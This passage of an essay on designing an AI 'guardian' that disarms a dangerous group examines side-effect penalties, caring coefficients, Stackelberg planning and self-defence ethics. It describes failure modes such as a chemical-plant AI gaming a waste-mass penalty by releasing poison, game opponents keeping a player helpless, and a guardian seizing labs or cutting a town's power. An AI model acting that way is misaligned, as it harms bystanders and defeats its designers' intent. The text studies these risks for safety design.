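Removing the synthesiser still carries a penalty of 1 because X can then no longer make the vaccine. The synthesiser is a dual-use capability, meaning that it serves both a dangerous goal and a harmless one, and the guardian can't remove it for only one of them. The designer could reduce the penalty to 0 by giving the vaccine no weight either, but X would still be unable to make the vaccine, and the guardian would no longer have any reason to prefer a plan that preserved that ability.

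Only a different plan can avoid the loss. Suppose the guardian could move the synthesiser to the hospital, where the staff would watch X use it. X could still make the vaccine but not the weapon, and the penalty would be 0.

Even this plan incurs a penalty if the designer wants to protect people's ways of doing things as well as their goals. Klassen and colleagues define a stricter score that counts another agent's existing plan as lost if it no longer works, even when the agent could reach the goal another way. In their wildlife world, the truck's best route leaves one goal out of reach but breaks two of the animals' plans. Moving the synthesiser would likewise break X's plan to make the vaccine in its own laboratory. The stricter score seems fairer to people who have built their work around a particular method, but it adds to the penalty for almost any intervention.

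Whether a clean plan exists depends on the technology. If the weapon needs an ingredient that the vaccine does not, the guardian can take that ingredient and leave the synthesiser. If the vaccine needs everything the weapon needs, the guardian has to supervise X or accept the loss.

### Why a dangerous goal can forfeit protection

Utilitarians have a similar problem with malicious wants. In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, the economist John Harsanyi defends a theory that defines social utility by people's preferences. He holds that a person's own wants are the ultimate test of what is good for them, but he replaces the preferences people show in their behaviour with the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts and reasoned carefully. A well-informed sadist may still want to hurt people, so Harsanyi also excludes "sadism, envy, resentment, and malice" from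 social utility.

His reason is that our moral commitments to other people rest on goodwill and sympathy, and goodwill towards one person can never oblige us to help him hurt another out of spite. The spiteful person remains a member of the moral community, "but not with his whole personality". Giving the weapon a weight of zero works similarly. X's wish to make the weapon counts for nothing, but its vaccine and teaching count as much as anybody's work.

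But Harsanyi sorts preferences by motive, which is a poor guide for a guardian. A group might want a pathogen to deter an enemy or to sell, without any malice towards the people it could kill. The designer has to exclude goals by their effects on others. Harsanyi knew his list was incomplete. He cites the philosopher Leonard Nelson's view that we need to respect only legitimate interests, but complains that Nelson gave no clear criterion for legitimacy. Harsanyi thought a satisfactory theory of which interests are legitimate would be a major step forward.

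The political philosopher Robert Goodin (2010), in *Laundering preferences*, also begins with preferences "so awfully perverse as to forfeit any right to our respect". He distinguishes output filters, which rule out certain social decisions whatever people want, as constitutional rights do, from input filters, which exclude certain preferences from consideration. A rule that the guardian may never cut a power grid would be an output filter, and a weight of zero on the weapon is an input filter. Goodin prefers input filters because a government that counts a degrading preference disrespects the people it degrades, even if the preference never prevails. A guardian's designer has a more practical reason to want both. The zero weight is needed to lower the penalty for disarming X, but it doesn't protect the town, which needs the rule about the grid.

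Goodin tries to justify this laundering from people's own preferences, so that nobody has to impose an outside standard. One of his arguments, which fits disarmament well, is that people may agree to give up wants that would hurt others if everyone else does the same. He allows this agreement to be hypothetical. Most people would surely give up the ability to make a pathogen on those terms. This is a good argument for treating the goal the same way no matter who holds it, but it is weaker against X, which may never have agreed to anything.

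Ignoring a want is also different from preventing someone from acting on it. Goodin presents laundering as a mild form of paternalism, partly because it disregards certain demands without restraining anyone, whereas a guardian does restrain people. His argument therefore supports leaving the weapon out of the penalty, but when the operators set the task, they have to justify taking the weapon away by the harm it would do.

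### The objection that the penalty now needs values

An exclusion list brings back some of the value judgements that impact penalties were meant to avoid. The London Review of Books' *Human Welfare* recounts that Amartya Sen and Bernard Williams called the corresponding move in ethics "idealisation", which means replacing people's actual preferences with cleaned-up versions.

Lindner and colleagues argue that impact penalties require such judgements. They divide a designer's ideal reward into one part for the task and another for how to treat everything else. Penalising change is a rough substitute for the second part. It works to the extent that people have already arranged the world to suit themselves, so that most large changes are bad.

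Lindner and colleagues illustrate this failure with an AI that runs a chemical plant. It gets a reward for production and a penalty for the mass of waste it releases. Several reactions make the product, each with different waste, and the AI picks one with high output and little waste by weight. That waste may be mostly poison, while another reaction would have released a larger mass of something harmless, such as oxygen. Changing $\lambda$ doesn't help, because a high value shuts down the plant and a lower one still lets the AI choose the poisonous reaction. They add that the penalty would also discourage the AI from capturing carbon dioxide, even if it found a free way to do so.

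They note that the general formula, which has a weight for each source of value, allows such distinctions. But they say that how to specify the values is "still an open problem".

A guardian's designer can't be neutral about which goals to protect, but some mistakes in the list of excluded goals are easier to notice than others. If the list omits a dangerous goal, the guardian incurs a penalty for blocking it and may not act, which its operators will see. If the list includes a harmless goal, the guardian can block it without penalty, and the operators may not find out until someone complains. A short list is therefore safer when there is time to correct it, but there may not be time when a weapon is nearly finished.

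The chemical plant is also an easy case, since oxygen is harmless no matter who releases it. But many things a guardian would have to judge are harmless in one use and deadly in another.

### How treaties draw the line by purpose

Arms control has dealt with this difficulty for decades. The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill, incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. This definition covers many industrial products, but the convention exempts most of them under its general purpose criterion. In the text published by the OPCW, which implements the convention, toxic chemicals and their precursors count as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons,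 and law enforcement.

Intentions are hard to observe, so the exemption also requires that the "types and quantities" of the chemicals be consistent with the stated purpose. A company that says it makes pesticide has to hold the chemicals that pesticide requires, in amounts a pesticide maker could use. Elsewhere the convention sets numerical limits. For example, a plant that could make less than one tonne a year of the chemicals in question does not count as a chemical weapons production facility.

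A guardian's designer could describe goals in the same way. The excluded goal would be holding a pathogen of a type, or in an amount, that no permitted purpose explains. X's vaccine work would stay on the protected list as long as X's stocks looked like those of a vaccine laboratory.

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) also separates permitted from forbidden uses by purpose. Under Article IV, all parties have an "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy "for peaceful purposes" if they comply with Articles I and II, which forbid the spread of nuclear weapons. Uranium enrichment can serve either purpose. Power reactors usually need uranium with a slightly raised share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and a bomb needs a much higher share, but the same centrifuges can produce both.

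Iran shows how hard this line is to enforce. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use, that talks on monitoring could not go ahead while Iran was under threat of military attack. Iran also reaffirmed its commitment to resume its obligations to the agency once conditions allowed. Later that month, the United States, Britain, France and Germany demanded that Iran restore the agency's access and warned that Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium remained unverified, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026). In December, Iran's mission in Vienna rejected a proposed 3% limit on enrichment. It argued that neither the Nuclear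 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) nor any other binding instrument sets such a limit, according to the state broadcaster Press TV's *Iran mission rejects arbitrary caps on ‘inalienable’ right to enrichment* (2026).

Article IV doesn't specify an enrichment percentage. Each side can appeal to the treaty, and only inspections could show what the uranium is for. But inspections need Iran's cooperation, which Iran says it is withholding because of the threat of attack.

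A guardian would have the same trouble. Much of the evidence about X's purpose is inside X's laboratory, and X has good reason to hide it from a machine that can seize the building, even if X makes only vaccines. The guardian could instead rely on a numerical limit, which is easier to check. But a limit strict enough to rule out the weapon would probably also rule out some of the vaccine work.

### Disarmament as a planning problem

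Once the designer has chosen the excluded goal, the guardian's job is to make that goal as hard as possible for X while leaving the protected goals within reach. Making the excluded goal harder is a Stackelberg planning problem. *Stackelberg Planning* (Speicher, Steinmetz and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method for use in computer security and for testing how robust a system is. In one of its examples, a saboteur damages a road network, and the planner looks for the least damage that delays deliveries the most.

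A leader and a follower each have their own set of actions. The leader acts first, and the follower sees the resulting state and looks for the lowest-cost way to reach its goal. For every state $s$ that the leader can bring about, let $L(s)$ be the leader's minimum cost of getting there, and let $F(s)$ be the cost of the follower's lowest-cost plan from there. If the follower can no longer reach its goal, $F(s) = \infty$. The leader wants $L$ to be low and $F$ to be high. One state dominates another if it is at least as good on both counts and strictly better on one. The solution is the set of all states that no other state dominates. Speicher and colleagues keep the two costs separate so that users of the planner can see how much the follower's cost rises as the leader's does.

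For the guardian, $F$ becomes $F_W$, the minimum cost for X to reach the weapon. Protecting the other options requires a third quantity, $D(s)$, the goal side effect score with the weapon left out.

To see why $D$ matters, suppose cutting the grid takes 1 unit of effort, removing the synthesiser takes 3 and seizing the laboratory takes 5. If nobody intervenes, X can make the weapon with 10 units of effort.

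| Plan | Guardian's effort, $L$ | X's cost to make the weapon, $F_W$ | Other goals lost, $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 1. Remove one synthesiser | 3 | $\infty$ | 1 |
| 2. Seize the laboratory | 5 | $\infty$ | 3 |
| 3. Cut the power grid | 1 | $\infty$ | 6 |

An ordinary Stackelberg planner compares plans only on $L$ and $F_W$, so cutting the grid dominates both of the gentler plans because it stops X just as surely with less effort. The planner might not even examine the gentler plans. In the simplest version of the search that Speicher and colleagues describe, once the planner has found a state in which the follower cannot succeed, it saves time by discarding every line of action that takes more effort. A designer therefore can't run a standard planner and pick the gentlest plan it returns, since the gentler plans may already have been discarded.

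With $D$ as a third objective, removing the synthesiser is not ruled out, because it loses fewer protected goals than cutting the grid. Seizing the laboratory is worse than removing the synthesiser on both effort and goals lost. The designer still has to choose between the remaining options. A sensible rule is to consider only states in which $F_W(s)$ is at least some bound $B$, choose the one with the lowest $D(s)$, and use effort only to break ties. Under this rule, the guardian would remove the synthesiser.

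The bound $B$ need not be infinite. If X could never raise more than 100, a plan that pushed the cost of the weapon to 150 would disarm X in practice. A finite bound gives the guardian more ways to spare the vaccine. For example, close supervision might make the weapon very expensive, though still possible, while adding little to the cost of making vaccine. A finite bound also deals with plans that merely delay the weapon. If the designer uses one, the protected goals should be measured by cost too. Otherwise the guardian could make the vaccine ten times as expensive and $D$ would still be 0.

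Behnke and Steinmetz (2024), in *On the Computational Complexity of Stackelberg Planning and Meta-Operator Verification*, analyze how hard such problems are. They ask whether the leader can make the follower's goal unreachable and, separately, whether the leader can, within a given budget, push the follower's cost above a bound. In general, both questions are in the same complexity class as ordinary planning. If plans have to be reasonably short, however, Stackelberg planning is harder, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. Checking a disarmament plan means establishing that every possible reply by X fails, whereas one can check an ordinary short plan by running through it.

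That check also covers only the replies in the planner's model. If X knows a supplier that the guardian doesn't know about, the planner will report an infinite cost for a weapon that X can still build. As with goal-preserving plans, X also cannot react until the guardian has finished.

### Goals that are too broad or too narrow

All of this depends on how the designer describes the excluded goal. Suppose the designer excludes "chemistry" instead of the weapon. X's vaccine and the hospital's diagnostics, which need chemical tests, then have no weight. The losses-only penalty is 0 for removing the synthesiser, 1 for seizing the laboratory and $4-3p$ for cutting the grid. At $p = 0.9$ the blackout has a penalty of 1.3, compared with 2.4 when the designer excludes the weapon alone. The guardian could also close the hospital's testing laboratory, or one at a hospital with no connection to X, without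 any penalty. An exclusion that is too broad shows up as complaints from harmless users about actions that the guardian scored at or near zero.

A description that is too narrow leaves substitutes available. If the designer excludes only one named pathogen, X can switch to a similar one. The guardian will report success because X's cost of making the named pathogen is infinite. Worse, a long, automatically generated list of protected goals may well include making the second pathogen, with a weight of 1, in which case the penalty would protect the substitute weapon. The typical sign of this problem is that the guardian has to keep returning to the same group, each time for a different substance.

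The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids much of this by using a broad description for its ban and separate schedules of particular chemicals to direct verification. The ban applies to anything toxic that lacks a permitted purpose, regardless of how or where someone made it, so it covers a newly invented poison from the start. A guardian's designer could likewise define the excluded goal by its effect and purpose, and use a list of known substances and machines only to decide where the guardian should look first.

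## Choosing whose options to protect

A penalty that excludes the weapon still protects X's vaccine work and teaching as fully as the hospital's emergency care. A designer may think this too generous to a group that is preparing an attack, or may doubt that any list of dangerous goals will cover every substitute X could turn to. The alternative is to weight options by who holds them, giving all of X's goals, even the harmless ones, the same reduced weight and everyone else's a weight of 1. This breaks the rule that all persons count alike, so the designer has to justify the reduced weight as well as choose its value.

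### Caring coefficients

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, who ran the experiment with two agents and one factory key, call such weights caring coefficients. They number the acting agent 1 and give each agent $i$ a coefficient $\alpha_i$. If the acting agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and arrives in state $s'$, its reward is

$$r'(s,a,s') = \begin{cases} \alpha_1 r_1(s,a,s') & \text{if } s' \text{ is not terminal} \\ \alpha_1 r_1(s,a,s') + \gamma \sum_i \alpha_i \sum_j P(V_{ij})\, V^{(i)}_j(s') & \text{if } s' \text{ is terminal} \end{cases}$$

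Here $r_1$ is the reward for the agent's own task, and a terminal state is one in which the agent's work is over. The agent is unsure what others want, so it has several guesses for each of them. $V^{(i)}_j(s')$ is the total reward agent $i$ can expect from $s'$ onwards if guess $j$ is right, $P(V_{ij})$ is the probability that this guess is right, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor for future rewards.

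Because the formula counts other agents only at the end, an agent can sometimes avoid a bad score by never finishing. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that this doesn't happen if the agent is always able to finish, every step gives it a negative reward and it doesn't discount the future. But a guardian might stay on duty for years, so it would do better with their formula for agents that act at the same time. At every step, that formula gives the acting agent a share $\alpha_i$ of the reward it expects agent $i$ to receive.

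They used that formula in the key experiment, in a small grid called Craft-World. The first agent's own coefficient was 1, and they varied its coefficient for the second agent.

| Coefficient for the second agent | What the first agent does with the key | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.011 | Leaves with it | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| About 0.011 to 1 | Returns it on the way out | −25 | −33 | −58 |
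| Above 1 | Lets the second agent use it first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

Once the coefficient is high enough to make the first agent return the key, the agent's behaviour doesn't change again until the coefficient passes 1, because waiting loses it another 8 points and spares the second agent a loss of exactly 8. A coefficient of 0.02 therefore prevents as much of the total loss as a coefficient of 1. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to give a target a low weight, since the guardian would still spare X any large loss that was easy to avoid.

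It would not spare X a loss that was hard to avoid. In another experiment, an agent had to leave the key to a mail room in one of three places, and five other agents might need it later. With a coefficient of 1, it left the key in the nearest room, which only two of the five could enter. At 5, it walked to a room that four of them could enter. It went to the common area, which all five could reach, only at 25.

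More caring isn't always better, either. When the two agents in Craft-World took turns instead of working at the same time, a high caring coefficient led the first agent to carry extra materials to the factory for the second. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues found that this lowered the agents' average reward, because the first agent lost more reward by doing the extra work than the second gained from it.

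### Protecting the worst-off, or counting only losses

The sum over agents lets a large benefit to one person make up for a loss to another. A variant inspired by the philosopher John Rawls replaces the sum with the figure for whoever would be worst off,

$$\gamma \min_i\, \alpha_i \sum_j P(V_{ij})\, V^{(i)}_j(s')$$

A losses-only variant, which uses one coefficient for everybody, replaces it with

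$$\gamma\,\alpha_2 \sum_{V} P(V)\, \min\big(V(s'),\, V(s_0)\big)$$

where $s_0$ is the state in which the agent started.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues compared these rules in a world where six agents, each with its own entrance, want to play with a doll. Under the sum rule, the first agent leaves the doll close to most of the others. When only the worst outcome counts, it leaves the doll where the farthest agent's walk is as short as possible. Under the losses-only rule, it puts the doll back where it was, because moving it would make things worse for agent 6.

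The worst-off variant works badly when the target has a low coefficient. Suppose the guardian measures how well off each party is by how many goals that party can still reach. After the guardian removes the synthesiser, X has one goal left, the hospital two and the town three. If X's coefficient is 0.25, the weighted figures are 0.25, 2 and 3, so the guardian treats X as the worst-off party and works for X's benefit. If X's coefficient is 0, the minimum is 0 under every plan, so blacking out the town scores the same as removing the synthesiser. A designer who wants this variant should leave X out of the minimum. The three plans then score 2, 1 and 0, which is the right order.

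The losses-only variant is easier to adapt. If the designer replaces the starting state with the forecast of inaction and gives each agent its own coefficient, the variant becomes the losses-only penalty from the laboratory example, with a separate weight for X.

### The garden and the fence

Raising the weight of the people one wants to protect, unlike lowering the target's, changes how bystanders count against each other. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues show this with three agents who want to reach an exit and lose 1 point each per step. The shortest path crosses agent 2's garden, and agent 2 loses 20 points whenever somebody walks through it. The acting agent gives itself and agent 3 a coefficient of 1.

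The acting agent walks through the garden if its coefficient for agent 2 is 0, and goes around if it is 1. At 10, it also gives up 50 points to build a fence, which forces agent 3 to take the longer path too. The fence prevents agent 2 from losing 20 points when agent 3 would have come through. At a coefficient of 10, those points count as 200, which is more than the points lost to the fence and agent 3's extra steps combined. At a coefficient of 1, they count as only 20, so the fence isn't worth building.

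A guardian that gave the hospital a weight of 10 could similarly impose large losses on the town for the hospital's sake. Leaving every bystander's weight at 1 and changing only the target's is safer.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues warn that somebody could also set a coefficient so that the agent "purposefully diminishes others' wellbeing and/or agency". In their mild example, the acting agent gives a negative weight to a deer's ability to eat the vegetables in a garden, and builds a fence to keep the deer out. The deer's other abilities keep their usual weight. A negative weight on X's weapon alone would work the same way, and would do little more than repeat the guardian's task. It is far more dangerous to give a negative weight to everything X can do.

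### Three weights for the target

Suppose the weapon is back on the list, each of X's three goals has weight $w$, and every bystander goal has weight 1. The losses-only penalties are then $2w$ for removing the synthesiser, $3w + (1-p)$ for seizing the laboratory and $3w + 4(1-p)$ for cutting the grid.

| Weight on X's goals | Plan 1: synthesiser | Plan 2: laboratory | Plan 3: power grid |
|---|---|---|---|
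| $0$ | $0$ | $1-p$ | $4-4p$ |
| at $p=0.9$ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| $-1$ | $-2$ | $-2-p$ | $1-4p$ |
| at $p=0.9$ | −2.0 | −2.9 | −2.6 |
| $0.25$ | $0.5$ | $1.75-p$ | $4.75-4p$ |
| at $p=0.9$ | 0.5 | 0.85 | 1.15 |

At a weight of 0, removing the synthesiser is still the best plan, but only because the hospital uses X's laboratory for its diagnostics. If the hospital had its own equipment, seizing the laboratory would also have a penalty of 0, and the guardian would have no reason to preserve X's ability to teach. It would probably pick whichever plan was quicker.

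At a weight of −1, the guardian earns a bonus for everything it takes from X. Seizing the laboratory now has the lowest penalty at any value of $p$ above 0, because it also takes away X's teaching, which has nothing to do with the weapon. Above $p = 0.75$, even the blackout beats removing the synthesiser. The guardian would also act against an X that posed no threat, since at $p = 0$ removing the synthesiser has a penalty of −2 and doing nothing has a penalty of 0. Weights much closer to 0 can also cause trouble, since seizing the laboratory beats removing the synthesiser whenever $w$ is below $-(1-p)$, which is −0.1 at $p = 0.9$.

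When X's goals have a weight of 0.25, removing the synthesiser is always better than seizing the laboratory, even if no bystander uses the laboratory, because the penalty for removal stays at 0.5 and the penalty for seizure is at least 0.75. The low weight also makes the guardian more willing to act. With a reward of 1.5 for ending the threat, removing the synthesiser yields 1.0, compared with −0.5 when X's goals count in full.

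A designer can combine the low weight with the exclusion of the weapon. At $p = 0.9$, the penalties are then 0.25, 0.6 and 0.9, and the guardian removes the synthesiser but never cuts the grid if the penalty multiplier $\lambda$ is between about 1.7 and 6. Excluding the weapon without using the low weight gives a range of 0.63 to 1.5, which is narrower both in absolute terms and in proportion.

### Game characters that minimise a player's freedom

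Video games offer some evidence of what an agent does with a negative weight on somebody else's freedom. Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius (2018), in *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean*, wanted opponents that could adapt to any change in a game without new programming. They built a dungeon game on a grid in which the player tries to reach a goal tile. The opponent knows nothing about winning or losing. On each turn it picks the action that maximises

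$$\alpha_A E_A + \alpha_P E_P + \alpha_T E_T$$

$E_A$ is the opponent's expected empowerment, meaning its influence over its own future, and $E_P$ is the player's. $E_T$ measures how much the opponent can influence what the player perceives, and including this term keeps the opponent close to the player. The usual weights on $E_A$, $E_P$ and $E_T$ were 0.5, −0.5 and 0.1, and the opponent looked three steps ahead.

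Guckelsberger and colleagues placed an opponent and a player on a platform surrounded by lava. At first, the opponent stood in the player's way. When they let it push, it pushed the player into the lava and blocked every route back. When they also let it heal the player, it still pushed the player into the lava, but once the player was nearly dead, it healed the player enough to survive but not enough to escape. In another level, it stepped on triggers that fired turrets at the player from a distance.

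Nobody had programmed any of these tactics. The healing also depended on how much the opponent valued its own power, since keeping the player alive gave it something to control. When Guckelsberger and colleagues lowered $\alpha_A$, the opponent let the player die. A guardian whose reward grew with its own influence and with X's losses would have a similar reason to keep X helpless and under its control.

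Guckelsberger and colleagues looked at a few simple levels and chose settings that produced striking behaviour, so their study doesn't establish how often this would happen elsewhere. But they had already used the same method with a positive weight on the player's empowerment, and those characters behaved like companions, so most of the difference came from the sign of that weight.

### What an attacker can be liable to lose

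Philosophers who write about self-defence also ask how much an attacker's interests should count. In *Proportionate Defense*, Jeff McMahan holds that people who are morally responsible for a threat of unjustified harm can become liable to defensive harm, meaning that they forfeit their right not to be harmed in a particular way, for a particular reason. This is a good justification for giving X's goals less weight than the hospital's without assuming that X's members matter less as people.

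McMahan separates liability from desert. If someone deserves to suffer, the suffering can be an end in itself, but a person can be liable to a harm only if it achieves something, such as preventing a worse harm to somebody else. Giving X a negative weight amounts to treating it as though it deserved to lose its options, because every loss improves the guardian's score whether or not it makes anyone safer. With a low positive weight, each loss lowers the score, so the guardian needs a reason to impose it. Proportionality in defence also depends on the harm to be prevented, rather than on the wrong already done, as in punishment. So once X has lost the weapon and any prospect of rebuilding it, X's weight should return to 1.

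A liable person still has two protections, necessity and proportionality, which people often confuse. Necessity compares a defensive act with other ways of stopping the same threat, and proportionality compares it with doing nothing. In McMahan's example of necessity, a man runs at a woman with a meat cleaver. If she has only a flame-thrower, he is liable to be killed, but if she also has a pistol and shoots well, he is liable only to be shot in the leg. What X is liable to lose likewise depends on the plans available to the guardian. If the guardian can move the synthesiser to the hospital and supervise X there, X is not liable to lose its vaccine work.

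Two further cases show roughly how low the weight should be. In *The Limits of Self-Defense*, McMahan imagines a victim who can stop a culpable attacker either by breaking his arm or by a method that breaks a bystander's finger. She should break the arm, although that is the greater harm, so the attacker's losses count for less than the bystander's. In the other case, she can either kill the attacker or use a method that leaves a bystander with a painful bruise. She should bruise the bystander, so the attacker's losses still count for something.

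The losses-only penalty makes the arm-and-finger judgement hard to reproduce. At $p = 0.9$, taking a goal from a bystander adds only 0.1 to the penalty, while taking one from X adds its full weight, because X would have survived its own attack. If all the weights were 1, the guardian would take nine goals from bystanders rather than take X's vaccine. If X's goals had a weight of 0.25, it would still take two. X's goal counts for less than one bystander goal only if its weight $w$ is below $1-p$, which is 0.1 here. The weight of 0.25 works in the laboratory example only because none of the three plans spares X by taking goals from a bystander. Under a net penalty this problem disappears, and any weight between 0 and 1 gives bystanders priority.

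Lazar (2012), in *Necessity in Self-Defense and War*, gives another argument against a weight of 0. Lazar thinks defenders should minimise "morally weighted harm", in which an attacker's interests count for less than other people's. Suppose shooting an attacker dead has a 0.9 chance of success, and disarming her, which breaks a rib, has a 0.85 chance. If her interests counted for nothing, the defender could kill her for the extra 0.05, which Lazar finds implausible. For a guardian that earns 1.5 for ending a threat, the extra 0.05 chance adds 0.075 to its expected reward. The penalty for taking even one more goal from X at a weight of 0.25 would be larger than that.

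The law of armed conflict comes close to a weight of 0. As Lazar notes, its rule for choosing between targets of similar military value depends only on the danger to civilians. But other rules protect soldiers. The St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which McMahan discusses, condemns weapons that needlessly aggravate the suffering of men who are already disabled. A designer who insisted on a weight of 0 would likewise need a separate rule against taking more from X than the task requires.

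Some philosophers deny that unnecessary force wrongs a culpable attacker. In McMahan's counterexample, a victim could stop an attacker by shooting him in one leg, but waits until the bullet will hit both. McMahan thinks the wound to the second leg wrongs the attacker, because nobody can be liable to pointless harm. Seizing X's laboratory is similar, because it also takes away the teaching and is no more certain to stop the attack. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) describes an intermediate position from Joanna Firth and Jonathan Quong, who argue that even a culpable attacker keeps a humanitarian right not to suffer serious harm that others could avoid with little sacrifice. A small coefficient had a similar effect with the factory key. Both sides think the unnecessary harm is wrong but disagree about who has a complaint, so a guardian's designer can use a positive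 weight without settling the dispute.

A low weight doesn't guarantee proportionality. In McMahan's example, a person who can avoid a vicious pinch only by killing the pincher has to put up with the pinch. A guardian that earned a reward of 1.5 for ending any threat could seize a laboratory to prevent a petty theft, and the lower X's weight, the more readily it would do so. The operators have to make the reward depend on how much harm the threat would cause. McMahan also thinks there is a maximum harm to which anyone can be liable. A fixed weight sets no such limit, so a large enough reward could outweigh the penalty for taking everything X has. A designer who agrees with McMahan should add a short list of things the guardian may never take from a target, such as medical care.

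### Innocent people inside a dangerous organisation

Self-defence cases usually involve one attacker who knows what he is doing, but X is an organisation. A single weight for X applies equally to the director who ordered the weapon, a technician who thinks she is making a vaccine, and a teacher who has never entered the laboratory.

Philosophers disagree about whether the technician is liable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people are liable under a culpability account only if they are to blame for a threat. The technician is not to blame. McMahan's responsibility account requires that they could foresee some risk. Under his account, a man is not liable if he makes a phone call without knowing that a terrorist has rigged the phone to set off a bomb, and the technician may be in a similar position. Under Judith Jarvis Thomson's causal account, even some blameless people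 are liable, because liability depends on whether they will violate somebody's rights if nobody stops them.

The size of someone's contribution doesn't settle whether they are liable. In one of the encyclopedia's cases, a man is drowning a victim in a bath, and 110 helpers each pour in a litre of water for $20, although 100 litres would be enough. No single litre makes a difference, yet it seems that the victim may kill a helper if she has no other way to escape. In another case, a bank robber falls asleep when he is supposed to be keeping watch. He contributes nothing to the robbery, but some philosophers think he is liable because he joined in the plan.

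McMahan faces the same problem with civilians whose state is fighting an unjust war. He thinks many of them bear slight responsibility, which might make them liable to small harms such as the effects of economic sanctions. But if that liability also made any further harm to them count for less, it would be easier to justify hurting them badly, which he finds disturbing. Giving everyone in X a low weight likewise makes it easier to justify hurting the technician and the teacher badly.

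Because caring coefficients belong to individual agents, the designer can split X into its members. Suppose the director alone pursues the weapon, while staff who know nothing about it pursue the vaccine and teaching. The director's goal keeps a weight of 0.25 and the staff's goals return to 1. At $p = 0.9$, the penalties are 1.25 for removing the synthesiser, 2.35 for seizing the laboratory and 2.65 for cutting the grid. Each is 0.25 higher than if the designer had excluded the weapon. So when most of an organisation is innocent, choosing whose options to protect gives nearly the same penalty as choosing which options to protect. The low weight matters mainly for the harmless goals of people who knew about the weapon, and a guardian that can't tell who knew should probably start everyone at 1.

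## Counting the options that disarmament saves

To exclude the weapon or give X's goals a low weight, the designer must name in advance what or who is dangerous. The net penalty avoids this. Every goal can keep a weight of 1, including those that involve X's weapon, because each bystander option that the guardian saves from an attack offsets one option that it removes.

In the laboratory example, this gives the guardian a reason to remove the synthesiser once $p$ is above 0.4. The other two plans are worth carrying out only if an attack is more likely than that, and cutting the power grid is worse than doing nothing even if the attack is certain.

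| Plan | Goals the plan removes | Break-even $p$, weapon counted | Break-even $p$, weapon left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Remove one synthesiser | 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 2. Seize the laboratory | 4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 3. Cut the power grid | 7 | never | never |

If a plan removes $k$ goals and the attack would remove $n$ bystander goals, the plan breaks even at $p = k/n$. The net penalty therefore limits how much harm the guardian can justify according to the size of the threat, whereas a fixed reward for ending any threat does not. Under the net penalty, a theft that threatens one bystander goal can never justify a plan that removes two.

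Counting the weapon as a legitimate option does fairly little harm here, since it only raises each threshold by 0.2. But that depends on the list of goals. If an automatically generated list contains ten pathogens that X could make, removing the synthesiser takes away eleven goals, and the guardian will never do that to save five. The number of goals at risk from an attack matters just as much. If the hospital and the town have fifty, even cutting the grid becomes worthwhile once $p$ exceeds 0.14. The guardian would still prefer to remove the synthesiser, but if it couldn't, it would black out the town over a 15% chance of an attack.

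Netting also lets a guardian offset harm with unrelated good deeds. Suppose the operators forbid any plan with a net penalty above 0. At $p = 0.5$, seizing the laboratory has a penalty of 1.5, so it is forbidden. But if the guardian also repairs a bridge that is about to collapse, saving two goals in another village, the combined plan has a penalty of −0.5 and is allowed. The designer should therefore give credit only for options that X's own attack would have destroyed.

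### Helpers that widen someone else's choices

Some evidence suggests that an agent can learn to stop attackers without being told who they are. In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer and colleagues (2021) trained helpers to give another agent, the leader, more choice. The helpers did not know the leader's goal. Their reward depended on how many different states the leader could reach in the future, or on an easier-to-compute substitute.

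One test was a game of tag in which pursuers try to catch the leader. The helpers joined after the leader and pursuers had learned to play. The substitute for counting the leader's options was how evenly its next move was spread over the available moves. A leader with nobody near it can go anywhere, but its moves are less evenly spread when it is cornered and has perhaps one sensible way to run.

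| Helpers | Catches per episode |
|---|---|
| None | 7.55 |
| Moving at random | 7.12 |
| Trained only to stay inside the playing area | 6.80 |
| Trained directly to prevent catches | 6.94 |
| Trained to prevent catches and stay inside the area | 6.80 |
| Trained to increase the leader's choice | 2.87 |

The helpers that increased the leader's choice learned to block the pursuers, which cut catches by 62%. Helpers trained on catches were hardly better than helpers that moved at random. The leader's range of choice probably gives a helper much more to learn from because it changes at every step, while a catch is a single event that the helper may have had little to do with.

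The method is sensitive to how far ahead the helper looks. In a grid world, a short-sighted helper blocked the leader it was supposed to help. If the count of reachable states stops after a few steps, it leaves out the states the leader could have reached later, so blocking the leader seems to do little damage. A guardian with a short forecast could similarly close a road to stop X today and miss how the closure affects the town over a year.

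The tag game also leaves out half of the disarmament problem, because it gave the pursuers' options no weight. A helper was not penalized for pinning a pursuer against a wall. Franzmeyer and colleagues had to specify whose choices mattered, though not who was dangerous. If the pursuers' choices had counted as much as the leader's, blocking several pursuers to free one leader might well have scored worse than leaving them alone.

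### Human power in bits

An objective that counts everyone must specify how much one person's gain is worth against another's loss. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (August 2026), Heitzig and Potham propose an AI whose whole aim is to increase human power and spread it fairly. They mean it as a general objective, and it is the most developed version of netting available to a guardian's designer.

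Their AI does not try to work out what anybody actually wants. It considers a wide range of goals that a person might have, and a model of how that person would behave with each one. For person $h$ and goal $g$, the capability $C_h^g$ is the probability that $h$ reaches the goal, discounted for delay. It is 1 if the person is already there and 0 if they will never get there. Individual power is then

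$$I_h = \log_2 \sum_{g} \big(C_h^{g}\big)^{\zeta}$$

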